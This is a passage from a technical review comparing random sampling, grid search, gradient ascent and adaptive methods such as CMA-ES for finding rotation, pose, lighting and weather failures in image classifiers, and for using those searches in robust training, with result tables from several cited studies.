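Restarts would remove most of this disadvantage. The climb from the foot of a peak to its top covers 3°, or ten steps of 0.3°, so the other 190 steps of a long climb are wasted. Splitting the 200 steps into 20 short climbs from random starts would find the tall peak 88% of the time, with an average result of about 4.5. But 200 gradient steps take as many passes as 400 random draws, and the best of 400 draws averages about 4.9. Climbing becomes more useful with more parameters, because the region near the top then makes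 up a smaller share of the peak, so random draws are less likely to land in it.

Engstrom and colleagues compared worst-of-10, which tries ten random points per image, with gradient ascent from a single start. If gradient ascent had started from those same ten points and kept the worst point visited, it would have done at least as well as worst-of-10. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it would have reduced accuracy to about 20% before taking a step. Restarts could therefore reverse the ranking of the two attacks. Gradient ascent would still be inefficient in this space, because ten climbs of 200 steps take 4,000 passes, while searching the whole grid takes 775.

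### How far ten draws fall short

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one random transformation causes an error on 39% of images, and 20.1% of images survive ten draws. Only 0.7% would survive if every image were equally vulnerable, but some are much harder to fool than others. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a small number of harmful transformations, although a significant share were misclassified under at least 20% of the grid.

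Ten random draws find an error on an image 89% of the time if a fifth of the transformations cause one, but only 10% of the time if one in a hundred does. In the second case, a grid of 775 transformations would include about eight that cause an error. On MNIST, the grid fooled the ordinary network on an additional 47% of the test images compared with ten draws. The gap was even larger for an MNIST network trained against PGD in pixel space, which had 51.2% accuracy under the worst of ten draws and 1.2% under the grid.

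The difference also depends on which parameters the adversary controls. Under the grid search, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 24.7% with rotations alone, 66.2% with shifts alone, and 2.8% with both, so many images fail only when turned and shifted together. Each added parameter can create more such errors, but it also increases the computation a fine grid needs.

A grid can miss errors that lie between its points. To check this, Yang and colleagues increased the grid from 775 points to 7,500, using ten values for each shift and 75 angles. Across three training methods and three data sets, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 result, for example, fell from 70.4% to 68.3%. This suggests that the coarser grid finds most of the errors, at least on small images.

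All the networks in this check had trained with worst-of-10, which may have removed some of the narrow failure regions that ordinary networks have. This hardly matters for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, since a perfect search could lower its accuracy by only another 2.8 points. The ImageNet figure of 31.4% is less certain. Its five shift values between −24 and 24 pixels are 12 pixels apart, so a finer grid could find more errors.

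Random search comes much closer to matching a grid search when it uses thousands of draws instead of ten. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked an ImageNet network with rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and size changes of up to 10%. The network was 74% accurate on unaltered images. For rotations alone, 2,000 random draws and 2,000 grid points both lowered accuracy to 58%. For all the changes together (four parameters), 8,000 random draws lowered it to 49% and a grid of 100,000 points lowered it to 46%. The random draws took 19 seconds per image and the grid took 251. The accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 images, so the three-point difference may come from only three images.

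GeoRobust, the method Wang and colleagues propose, divides the parameter space into boxes and keeps splitting the most promising ones. It also reached 46% for all the changes together, with about 1,300 queries per image. This figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because GeoRobust counts an image as robust only if the network would still classify it correctly in the estimated worst case. It can therefore count an image as vulnerable without having found an error. In the paper's broader comparison of ImageNet networks, one ResNet-50 classified 54.0% of images correctly under the attack, but only 31.1% counted as robust under the estimated bound.

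This bound is not a proof either, because it relies on the steepest slope the search has found so far, and a steeper slope elsewhere could hide a worse transformation. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, compute limits on every pixel value that provably hold over a whole range of rotations, shifts and other changes. Only a method of this kind can rule out errors between grid points. The researchers tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's.

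### Object poses in a renderer

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched over the position and orientation of three-dimensional models of objects such as school buses and traffic lights. Unlike rotating a photograph, this can change which side of the object is visible. A pose has six parameters, three for position and three for rotation. Orientation was unrestricted, so a bus could be upside down.

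The ImageNet classifier recognised the typical object in only 3.1% of random poses, so an attack that only had to cause an error would have been too easy to show which search was better. The researchers therefore made each search look for a pose that caused the classifier to choose one particular wrong label. The targets for each object were the 50 wrong labels that random search had found most often, which probably favoured random search.

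Every attack began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances from the camera, and kept the one that gave the target label the highest probability. It then had 100 iterations to improve on that pose. Random search drew new poses from between the two most promising distances. The other two attacks used gradient descent on the loss for the target label. One estimated the gradient by finite differences, changing each parameter slightly in both directions and comparing the losses. The other got the gradient from a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the scene and calculates how the picture changes with the parameters.

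| Search | Runs that reached the target label | Highest probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradient from finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient from the differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The figures are medians over the combinations of object and target. Gradient search with finite differences beat random search in this low-dimensional space, but it used far more computation for the same number of iterations. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its sine and cosine, which raised the number of parameters to nine, so every gradient needed 18 rendered images. One run of gradient search therefore took about 2,100 images, including the random start, compared with 400 for random search.

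Five independent runs of random search would take 2,000 images. If one run reaches a target 78% of the time, at least one of the five would reach it more than 99.9% of the time. Judged by success rate, random search therefore made better use of the rendering budget, at least for a typical target. It may still have been worse at finding extreme poses, since gradient search gave the target label a higher probability. The published figures don't show how much five random runs would have narrowed that gap.

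The differentiable renderer did badly because its gradients were noisy. In ordinary rendering, each pixel shows one surface, and a small movement can abruptly change which one. The differentiable version replaces this jump with a gradual change, so its gradient is only an approximation. To compensate, Alcorn and colleagues split the object's rotation into 50 successive rotations and adjusted all of them, which helped, but using six cameras did not. The two renderers also differed in lighting and detail, so the 32% is not directly comparable with the other results. In preliminary tests that used only the differentiable renderer, finite differences still worked better than its built-in gradients.

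So a derivative can exist without being useful for the search. Finite differences are practical with nine parameters, especially as the ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one. In pixel space, they would need 6,144 evaluations per step for a CIFAR-10 photograph, while backpropagation needs one backward pass.

Gradient descent over camera poses can also get stuck in poor local solutions outside adversarial attacks. *V2M4* (2025) reconstructs moving three-dimensional objects from video, which requires finding the camera pose from which a model best matches a frame. It avoids the local minima of direct gradient descent by using particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate poses move towards the best ones found so far.

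### Lighting, viewpoint and weather

Recent attacks that make realistic changes to images often use neither uniform sampling nor gradient ascent. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for lighting that makes vision-language models misread a picture. They described each light by its horizontal and vertical position, brightness and radius, and used an image generator to relight the scene. The generator's many denoising steps made gradients impractical, so they used CMA-ES, which samples lighting settings from a normal distribution, ranks them by loss, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. They argue that searching with a distribution also lowers the risk of getting stuck at a local optimum.

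*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes ViewFool, an earlier attack on camera angles that uses the same idea. ViewFool reconstructs an object from several photographs and then optimises a distribution of viewpoints. A penalty keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single view, but the paper notes that ViewFool still fails to find diverse adversarial viewpoints. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) chooses the coordinates, colour and angles of its lights with a genetic algorithm, which also needs only loss values.

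An attack that changes the weather in a picture can search over written editing instructions instead of numbers, as Song, Go and Jung (2026) do in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. A language model proposes one change each to the background, the weather and the object's surface, and an image editor makes them. The attack scores each picture by how close the classifier comes to an error, sends the best and worst proposals back to the language model, and tries combining the changes. A second check rejects pictures in which the main object has changed, since a wrong label would then not be evidence of a vulnerability.

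This attack had the highest success rate on all eight classifiers tested, with at most 100 queries per image. On seven of them, it also needed the fewest queries on average when it succeeded. However, Song and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks that make different kinds of changes to an image, so part of the advantage may come from the editor's larger changes instead of the search. Comparing it with random instructions, using the same editor and query limit, would show how much the feedback contributes.

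## Which search trains the more robust model over such changes, and at what cost?

For rotations and shifts, training on the worst of ten random draws makes a network much more robust than training on a single draw, but takes about six times as long. Training with five steps of gradient ascent takes a similar amount of computation and can make the network slightly more robust still, even though gradient ascent is a poor attack for these changes. For weather and lighting changes produced by an image generator, neither search consistently trains the more robust network.

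### Ten draws against one

Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on one random rotation and shift per image, and others on the worst of ten. The table compares the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, under one random draw, and under the 775-point grid.

| Data set | Training | Unaltered images | One random draw | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One random draw | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
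| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | One random draw | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | One random draw | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Worst-of-10 raised accuracy under the grid by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on ImageNet. On ImageNet, training on single random draws barely helped, because a network with ordinary training already scores 31.4% under the grid. On MNIST, training on single random draws left worst-of-10 little to gain.

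Worst-of-10 also did better than random augmentation on single random draws on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though random augmentation trains on such draws. This may be because a network soon handles most random alterations well, and easy examples barely change the weights. But worst-of-10 also used about six times as much computation. Engstrom and colleagues left the training schedules unchanged and did not report how random augmentation does with six times as many updates.

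The range of the random draws also affects robustness. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the training with rotations of up to 40° and shifts about a third larger, but kept the grid's original limits. Only about 42% of the draws fell within those limits, yet accuracy against the grid search rose from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10. Uniform draws from the original range seldom land near its corners, and the wider range may help by covering them better. On ImageNet, the wider range lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 50.2%.

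Another way to use extra computation is to classify several random rotations and shifts of each test image and take a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on single draws from the wider range had a grid accuracy of 61.7% without voting and 76.5% with it, which is higher than worst-of-10 training achieved without voting. Combining worst-of-10 training with voting gave 81.5%. Voting doesn't change the training time, but every later prediction takes several times as much computation.

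### The same training with both searches

Engstrom and colleagues did not train with gradient ascent over rotations and shifts, because they considered it too unreliable. Yang and colleagues did, using the same limits on both. They trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and averaged the results over five runs. They trained with every method for 80,000 updates, using 64 original images in each.

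Some of their networks minimised the loss on the altered image x′ alone, while others also had a penalty:

L(θ, x′, y) + λ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the list of raw scores the network gives to the classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the network to give the same scores before and after the alteration. The adversary still chooses x′ by searching for a high loss.

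The table shows accuracy under the grid. The cost column gives the number of passes through the network relative to training on one random draw without the penalty, assuming forward and backward passes take equally long.

| Search during training | Penalty | Relative cost | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | No | 1 | 58.3% | 82.6% |
| Worst-of-10 | No | 6 | 71.2% | 90.4% |
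| Gradient ascent, 5 steps | No | 6 | 69.7% | 87.3% |
| One random draw | Yes | 2 | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | Yes | 7 | 75.9% | 92.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 5 steps | Yes | 7 | 77.8% | 92.3% |

With the penalty, gradient ascent trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 1.9 points more robust than the one trained with random sampling. The standard errors were 0.3 and 0.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The SVHN difference of 0.3 points is within the noise. In a variant that trained on both altered and unaltered images, gradient ascent also did better on CIFAR-100, with 52.6% against 49.3%. With a different penalty, based on the predicted probabilities, it did better on CIFAR-10, with 78.9% against 77.3%.

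Without the penalty, worst-of-10 trained the more robust model on both data sets, but its margin on CIFAR-10 is less certain than it appears in the table. Yang and colleagues tried two batch sizes for training without a penalty and reported the better result. Elsewhere they give 70.4% for the same worst-of-10 method, only 0.6 points above gradient ascent. The corresponding figure on SVHN is 89.8%, still clearly ahead of gradient ascent.

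The penalty made more difference than the choice between the two searches. A single random draw with the penalty matched worst-of-10 without it, with about a third of the computation. Yang and colleagues chose λ using accuracy on the test images, so all the scores with a penalty are probably a little too high. This applies to both searches, so it should not affect the comparison between them much.

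Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving both searches equal computation. Yang and colleagues also measured running times and describe those of gradient ascent and worst-of-k as comparable. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, five gradient steps take as long as 15 random draws, so worst-of-10 used slightly less computation. That difference doesn't explain worst-of-10's lower score with the penalty, because even worst-of-20 reached only 76.8% on CIFAR-10.

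### More draws bring little

Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that a more reliable search would train even better models. Yang and colleagues' results with different numbers of draws support this only weakly. With the penalty on raw scores, increasing the draws from 1 to 10 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid by 4.4 points, and increasing them from 10 to 20 added only 0.9. With the penalty on probabilities, the gains were 3.8 and 0.2 points.

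Doubling the draws from 10 to 20 makes the search stronger, since the average share of alterations worse than the one it finds falls from 9% to 5%. But Yang and colleagues report that training took about three times as long with 20 draws as with 10. Based on the number of passes, we would expect it to take less than twice as long, so the extra time may come from how the code or the graphics card handled the larger number of images.

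A weak search can be enough partly because training repeats it. With 80,000 updates of 64 images, training uses each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images about 100 times, so worst-of-10 tries about 1,000 alterations of each image, more than the grid tries in one attack. This is not the same as a search with 1,000 draws, because the weights change between visits, but a later visit may still find an alteration that an earlier one missed.

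### Why can a weak attack train well?

Yang and colleagues note in their appendix that their strongest attack, the grid, is too slow for training, and that the highest accuracy under the grid comes from training with a search that hardly works as an attack. They do not explain this mismatch, but their results let us test some possible explanations.

Training with gradient ascent does much better than training on one random draw, with 69.7% against 58.3% on CIFAR-10 without the penalty and 77.8% against 71.5% with it. This suggests that the gradient steps add something beyond the random starting point, even though the published step sizes suggest that five steps may turn an image by only 1.5°. Either such small changes are useful in training, or the steps were larger than they appear.

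The penalty does not seem to make gradient ascent a much better attack, as it might if it smoothed the loss surface. Yang and colleagues attacked networks trained with gradient ascent as the adversary on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. On the CIFAR-10 network without the penalty, the grid lowered accuracy by 27.9 points and gradient ascent by 3.4, or 12% as much. With the penalty, the drops were 12.0 and 1.6 points, or 13%. The ratio changed equally little on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

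A more promising explanation is that the penalty lets the network learn from easy alterations. Suppose the network gives a picture of a dog a score of 10 for "dog" and 0 for each of nine other classes, and a rotation lowers the dog score to 6. The network still gives the right answer a probability of 98%, so the cross-entropy is only 0.02 and would hardly change the weights. But the squared difference between the two dog scores is 16, so the penalty can produce a substantial update.

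If this is right, the quality of the search should matter less with the penalty, and it does. On CIFAR-10, replacing one random draw with the worst of 10 gained 12.9 points without the penalty but only 4.4 with it. On SVHN, it gained 7.8 points without the penalty and 1.6 with it.

This explains why a weak search may be good enough, but not why gradient ascent beats worst-of-10. One reason may be that gradient ascent produces more varied training examples. Worst-of-10 can repeatedly choose alterations from the same hard region, while a short gradient ascent ends near its random start, so its examples spread over the whole of Δ. Variety alone is not enough, because single random draws are even more varied and do worse. Recording where each search ends during training would show whether worst-of-10 concentrates on a few regions.

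### The effect on unaltered images

Adversarial training in pixel space usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by several points. With rotations and shifts, the drop is much smaller. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, worst-of-10 without the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 92.1% to 91.8% and raised it on SVHN from 95.5% to 96.0%. With the penalty on raw scores, accuracy was 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.3% on SVHN. Gradient ascent gave almost the same results, 89.9% and 96.1%.

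Yang and colleagues prove that there need not be any trade-off, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the best solution. The argument goes like this:

1. Divide all possible images into groups, where each group contains the allowed rotated and shifted versions of one picture. No image belongs to two groups.
2. Assume that the right label does not depend on which version in the group we see.
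3. If a classifier gives different outputs within a group, take the output with the lowest expected loss and use it for the whole group. The average loss does not go up.
4. The output is now the same for every version, so the worst-case loss in the group equals the ordinary loss. One classifier can therefore minimise both.

The first step fails for pixel noise because two different pictures can both turn into the same third image within the allowed limits, so they cannot belong to separate groups. The theorem is about the best possible classifier, and the small loss on CIFAR-10 shows that the one training finds can behave differently. SVHN fits the assumptions better because its house numbers naturally appear at different angles, so learning to handle rotations also helps with the unaltered test images.

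### Searching the settings of an image generator

Robey and colleagues compared the searches over changes in brightness, contrast and weather, most of which came from a learned image generator. They trained a network in three ways, each of which also included the loss on the unaltered image:

- Model-based Robust Training draws k random settings and trains on the worst.
- Model-based Adversarial Training takes k gradient steps through the generator's settings.
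- Model-based Data Augmentation draws k random settings and trains on all of them.

The usual values of k were 10, 10 and 3. Counted as before, these methods need about 7, 12 and 4 times as many passes through the classifier as ordinary training. All three also have to run the generator, and gradient ascent has to differentiate through it.

The table shows accuracy on test images from the new conditions. GTSRB and CURE-TSR are sets of traffic-sign images. None of the methods trained on labelled images from the new conditions, but the generator learned from unlabelled ones.

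| Data set and change | Ordinary training | Worst of 10 draws | 10 gradient steps | All of 3 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, higher brightness | 30.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% | 69.5% |
| SVHN, higher contrast | 55.9% | 74.3% | 55.2% | 74.1% |
| GTSRB, higher brightness | 40.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% | 48.3% |
| GTSRB, higher contrast | 44.5% | 68.4% | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
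| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 73.7% |

Gradient ascent beat the worst of ten draws by 14 points for brightness on GTSRB and by 2 points for haze, and tied with it for rain, but lost by 13 to 19 points on three of the other four changes. Over all seven, accuracy averaged 69.4% for the worst of ten draws, 68.5% for taking three draws and training on all of them, and 64.2% for gradient ascent. Robey and colleagues also trained with PGD in pixel space, which averaged 48.1%, slightly below the 49.0% of ordinary training. The kind of change searched therefore mattered more than the search method.

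The two sampling methods were never more than 2.5 points apart. This makes sense if the code matches the published pseudocode, which chooses one set of draws for a whole minibatch. With a batch of 64, even choosing among 50 sets would raise the typical image's loss by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The worst-of-10 method may have been close to ordinary random augmentation, and we can learn little from the results about choosing the worst draw for each image.

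The gradient method was also handicapped because it always started from δ = 0, which for a learned snow generator means one particular style of snow. With random starts, different runs of gradient ascent could have reached different kinds of weather, as they reach different angles in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

Robey and colleagues then varied k for higher brightness on SVHN.

| k | Worst of k draws | k gradient steps | All of k draws |
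|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| 50 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 79.7% |

Increasing the number of draws from one to 20 raised accuracy by 2 points when the model trained on the worst draw, while training on more of the draws at once slightly lowered accuracy. Training with one gradient step gave higher accuracy than training with more. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find more challenging conditions, but accuracy jumps at 20 steps and falls again at 50, so chance may explain part of the pattern. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. With k = 10, worst-of-k scores 82.6% in this table and 70.9% in the previous one, although both have the same label. Gradient ascent scores 75.7% and 52.2%, respectively.

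Robey and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted images, so we cannot tell from these experiments which search came nearer to the worst case. On SVHN contrast, gradient ascent did slightly worse than ordinary training, even though the sampling methods gained 18 points with the same generator. Gradient ascent may have pushed the generator towards images that look nothing like real variation in contrast.

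The quality of the generator matters for random draws too, and a better search cannot make up for a generator that fails to produce realistic changes. Robey and colleagues saved versions of an SVHN contrast generator at eight points in its training and used each to train classifiers on the worst of ten draws. The earliest version produced noise and gave almost no benefit, while versions with more training led to more accurate classifiers.

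For ImageNet, Robey and colleagues used the method of theirs that needed the least computation, training on all three randomly changed copies of each image. It raised accuracy on snowy images from 20.9% to 31.1%, and on images with altered brightness from 26.9% to 53.0%. Holding several copies of each image on the graphics card also took more memory, so they halved the batch size from 64 to 32.

An adversary can be more useful when some relevant conditions are rare. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019) compared training on random generator settings with training on the worst settings a search could find, using coloured handwritten digits and photographs of faces. The adversarial method gave more accurate classifiers when some variations were much more common than others in the generator's training data. Random draws reproduce this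 imbalance, so a rare colour stays rare during training. An adversary can keep choosing that colour as long as the classifier handles it badly.

### Remembering the worst alteration

A search can continue from where it left off each time a training image comes up, rather than starting afresh. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) tested this on MNIST with a simple evolution strategy. For each image, the strategy stores the worst alteration found so far and draws a new one from a bell curve around it. If the new alteration is at least as bad, it replaces the old one and the curve becomes 50% wider. Otherwise, the curve becomes about 10% narrower.

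The evolution strategy assumes that the worst alteration changes little between visits. With rotations and shifts only, it reached 86.2% accuracy under a grid search when trained with ten evaluations per update, compared with 87.2% for worst-of-10. With 50 evaluations it reached 90.1%, but training took about five times as long. Barbany Mayor did not train with worst-of-50, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the memory or just from the extra evaluations.

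Adding shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling raised the number of parameters to six. Grid search then required too much computation, so the table shows accuracy under random draws, averaged over three networks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Worst of 10 draws | Worst of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.1% | 75.9% | 39.6% |
| Evolution strategy, 10 evaluations | 92.3% | 54.0% | 24.1% |

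Two of the three networks trained with the evolution strategy scored 71.4% under ten draws, not far behind worst-of-10. The average implies that the third scored only about 19%. Part of worst-of-10's advantage may also come from the test using the same kind of search as its training.

Even the best network lost nearly half its remaining accuracy when the attack went from ten draws to 100. With three parameters, training with ten draws per update had given 87% accuracy under a full grid. Ten draws cover a six-dimensional space much more thinly, and the allowed changes were more severe. A network can therefore do well against the search it trained with and still fail under a longer one.

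Barbany Mayor also tried CMA-ES, but all four versions failed. In two of them, the network scored 9.8% on every test, the score it would get by giving every image the same label. The other two scored about 30% on unaltered images and less than 1% under ten random draws. Each search had only 12 evaluations per update to learn a six-by-six covariance matrix, which has 21 independent entries.

The two worst versions may also have suffered from a mistake. To stop the search from shrinking to a point, they divided the covariance matrix by its determinant, which was meant to fix the determinant at 1. In six dimensions, that requires dividing by the sixth root of the determinant. Dividing by the determinant itself turns a determinant of 0.5 into 32 and, if nothing else changes, the next division turns 32 into about 0.00000003, so the search would swing between drawing far too widely and hardly moving.

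The failure is therefore weak evidence about adaptive search in general. Nugent and Deng trained successfully with CMA-ES in up to 69 dimensions, using a simpler covariance matrix with no correlations between parameters. Their method also avoids most of the extra computation an inner adversary usually needs, because it trains on every scene the search scores, whereas worst-of-10 discards nine of the ten images it evaluates. As a result, training runs about as fast as it does on uniform draws.

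## When does uniform sampling miss failures that adaptive search finds?

Uniform sampling misses failures that fill a tiny share of the parameter space, but adaptive search can still find them if the loss rises gradually toward them. The main evidence comes from Nugent and Deng, who ran several searches on the same networks, with a million queries per search. On networks that estimate which way surfaces face, the worst error found averaged 8.2° for uniform sampling and 43.4° for CMA-ES, an adaptive search.

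### Four kinds of generated scene

Nugent and Deng wrote four scene generators:

- **Normals** (25 parameters) draws a wavy checkerboard surface. The network estimates which way the surface faces at each pixel, and the error is the average angle between its estimate and the truth.
- **Chair-Simple** (13 parameters) draws a room with a chair and other furniture. The network decides whether each pixel belongs to a chair, and the error is the average cross-entropy.
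- **Chair-Full** (69 parameters) sets the same task with up to eight objects in the room.
- **Pose** (49 parameters) draws a person among furniture. The network estimates the positions of the visible joints, and the error is the average distance in millimetres.

Because the adversary chooses the whole scene, the objective has no average over images:

min over θ of max over u ∈ [0, 1]^D of L(θ, u)

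Here u contains the D parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and L is the network's error on the resulting scene.

### How CMA-ES searches

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a cloud of likely bad scenes, described by a normal distribution, and moves the cloud towards higher losses. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes the procedure for finding a minimum. For finding a maximum, one round goes like this:

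1. Draw λ points from the normal distribution, xₖ = m + σ · N(0, C). The mean m is the centre of the cloud, the covariance matrix C sets its shape, and σ sets its overall size.
2. Compute the loss at each point and rank the points from highest to lowest.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the best points, often the top half, with the largest weight on the highest loss.
4. Reshape the cloud. C grows in the directions that led from the old mean to the best points, and σ grows if recent moves of the mean have pointed the same way.

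Reshaping the sampling cloud helps when the loss has a long, narrow ridge, because the cloud stretches along it and fewer samples fall off the ridge's sides. Hansen compares this to the effect of optimisers that estimate second derivatives, although CMA-ES uses no derivatives.

A simplified calculation shows how much the feedback helps. In the linear model with 25 equally weighted parameters, about one uniform draw in 280,000 reaches half the maximum rise in loss. An adaptive search could instead start at the centre, draw 14 points per round with a standard deviation of a tenth of each parameter's range, and move its mean to the unweighted average of the best seven. The loss at the mean would then rise by about 3% of the maximum per round. Ignoring the edges of the space, the search would reach half the maximum rise in 17 rounds, or about 240 evaluations, without changing the shape of its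 sampling distribution.

CMA-ES uses only the order of the losses, so very small differences guide it as well as large ones. It would make the same moves on the losses u and u¹⁰⁰⁰ from the earlier example, even though the second is almost flat over most of its range. This matters for the chair tasks, where the median error of a trained network is below 0.001 and the worst errors are thousands of times that size.

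### A million queries each

Nugent and Deng ran six searches on fixed networks. They used uniform sampling, DIRECT-L (which divides the search space into boxes), TuRBO with restarts, and three evolutionary methods: CMA-ES, differential evolution, and a genetic algorithm. Differential evolution proposes new points by adding the scaled difference between two existing points to a third, and the genetic algorithm recombines and randomly changes existing points. The table shows the highest error each search found on networks trained on uniform draws, averaged over five networks per task.

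| Search | Normals | Chair-Simple | Chair-Full | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 8.2° | 0.57 | 0.028 | 198 mm |
| DIRECT-L | 3.1° | 0.01 | 0.025 | 81 mm |
| Differential evolution | 38.3° | 2.59 | 0.050 | 624 mm |
| CMA-ES | 43.4° | 4.52 | 1.91 | 513 mm |
| TuRBO | 33.9° | 4.44 | 0.41 | 711 mm |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.9° | 4.70 | 0.64 | 674 mm |

For Chair-Simple, a network that gave every pixel a 50% chance of belonging to a chair would have an error of 0.69. Uniform sampling found no scene with an error that high, while CMA-ES found scenes where the network was confidently wrong about much of the picture. In Chair-Full, CMA-ES found an error 68 times as high as uniform sampling did.

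By the rank formula, scenes worse than the worst of a million uniform draws probably fill at most three millionths of the space. But a 25-dimensional cube with that volume still spans 60% of the range of every parameter, and a 69-dimensional one spans 83%. An adaptive search can therefore reach such scenes by combining many moderate changes, each of which makes the scene a little harder, whereas a uniform draw has to get nearly all of them right at once.

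DIRECT-L uses earlier results to guide its search, yet it did worse than uniform sampling on all four tasks. It divides the space into boxes and evaluates their centres. Cutting each of 25 ranges into three would produce about 850 billion boxes, so with a million queries it can divide the space only very coarsely.

Nugent and Deng also tested each network on the worst scenes found for all the other networks with the same task. This cross-model test pooled 150 million queries per task and gave one final worst case for each of 100 networks. CMA-ES had found 45 of these scenes, differential evolution 23, TuRBO 17, the genetic algorithm 15 and uniform sampling none.

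Adaptive search can also miss failures that uniform sampling finds. On Chair-Simple networks trained against CMA-ES, a million uniform draws found an average worst error of 0.38, while CMA-ES found 0.07. TuRBO found 1.71 on the same networks, so severe failures remained. Training may have removed the failures that CMA-ES could reach by climbing gradually and left isolated ones, which a random draw or a search with many restarts is more likely to hit.

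Adaptive search also needs a score that shows which points are closer to failure. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tested a robot's grasp, recording only success or failure, and its adaptive method did about as well as random sampling. The paper attributes this to the sparse score, which made the method depend on the failures in its initial data. CMA-ES would have a similar problem, because if all the points in a round succeed, they tie and the ranking gives no direction. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) used a graded score to test models that describe car interiors, and found failure rates up to five times as high with guided search as with random testing.

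### Training on the scenes that the search finds

Nugent and Deng's training method, Simple-PAT, avoids most of the cost of an inner adversary by training on every scene that the search evaluates. It runs 16 small CMA-ES searches alongside the training:

1. Draw 14 scenes from each of the 16 searches and 32 scenes uniformly, for a batch of 256.
2. Run the network forward on every scene and compute the errors.
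3. Give the errors to the searches, which use them to move and reshape their clouds.
4. Run the backward pass on the same batch and update the weights.
5. Every 40 updates, restart the weakest quarter of the searches at new random points.

Each scene takes one forward and one backward pass, as in uniform training, and updating 16 small clouds adds little. Rendering the 5.12 million Chair-Full scenes for one training run takes about four hours at 350 scenes per second. A search that discarded nine out of ten scenes would need about 40 hours to fill the same number of batches.

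The network changes during training, so a scene that is hard now may be easy a few updates later. Each search therefore collects results from two updates before it moves, which keeps it from settling too quickly on a short-lived peak. The restarts favour searches that have found high errors and are far from the others, because otherwise several could converge on the same scene. This and the uniform draws keep the batches varied.

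For one normals network, Nugent and Deng divided the range of each of six parameters into eight parts and counted the training scenes in the resulting 262,144 cells. The fullest 1% of cells received 40 times as many scenes as under uniform sampling, and the fullest 0.1% received 176 times as many. Uniform training would have to run longer by the same factors to show the network as many scenes from those cells.

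### Does it train a more robust network?

The comparison includes two ways of emphasising hard scenes without an adaptive search. One draws 256 scenes uniformly and trains only on the 13 with the highest losses, the worst 5%. It is the method here most similar to worst-of-k, since it keeps about one draw in 20. The other trains on the whole uniform batch but weights each scene in proportion to exp(β · loss). Nugent and Deng chose β so that the weights were about as concentrated as if 13 scenes shared all the weight equally.

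Every method used 20,000 updates, batches of 256 scenes, and five random seeds per task. The table gives the average worst error in the cross-model test, and the median error for two of the tasks. Adam and Muon are rules for updating the weights, and all the methods that emphasise hard scenes used Muon.

| Training scenes | Normals, worst | Normals, median | Chair-Simple, worst | Chair-Full, worst | Pose, worst | Pose, median |
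|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Adam | 50.6° | 1.6° | 4.66 | 3.22 | 927 mm | 26 mm |
| Uniform, Muon | 43.4° | 0.9° | 4.78 | 2.50 | 742 mm | 16 mm |
| Weighted by loss | 37.4° | 3.7° | 3.21 | 2.23 | 740 mm | 38 mm |
| Worst 5% of a uniform batch | 38.4° | 1.8° | 3.72 | 2.49 | 691 mm | 40 mm |
| Proposed by CMA-ES | 27° | 1.7° | 2.16 | 0.87 | 389 mm | 27 mm |
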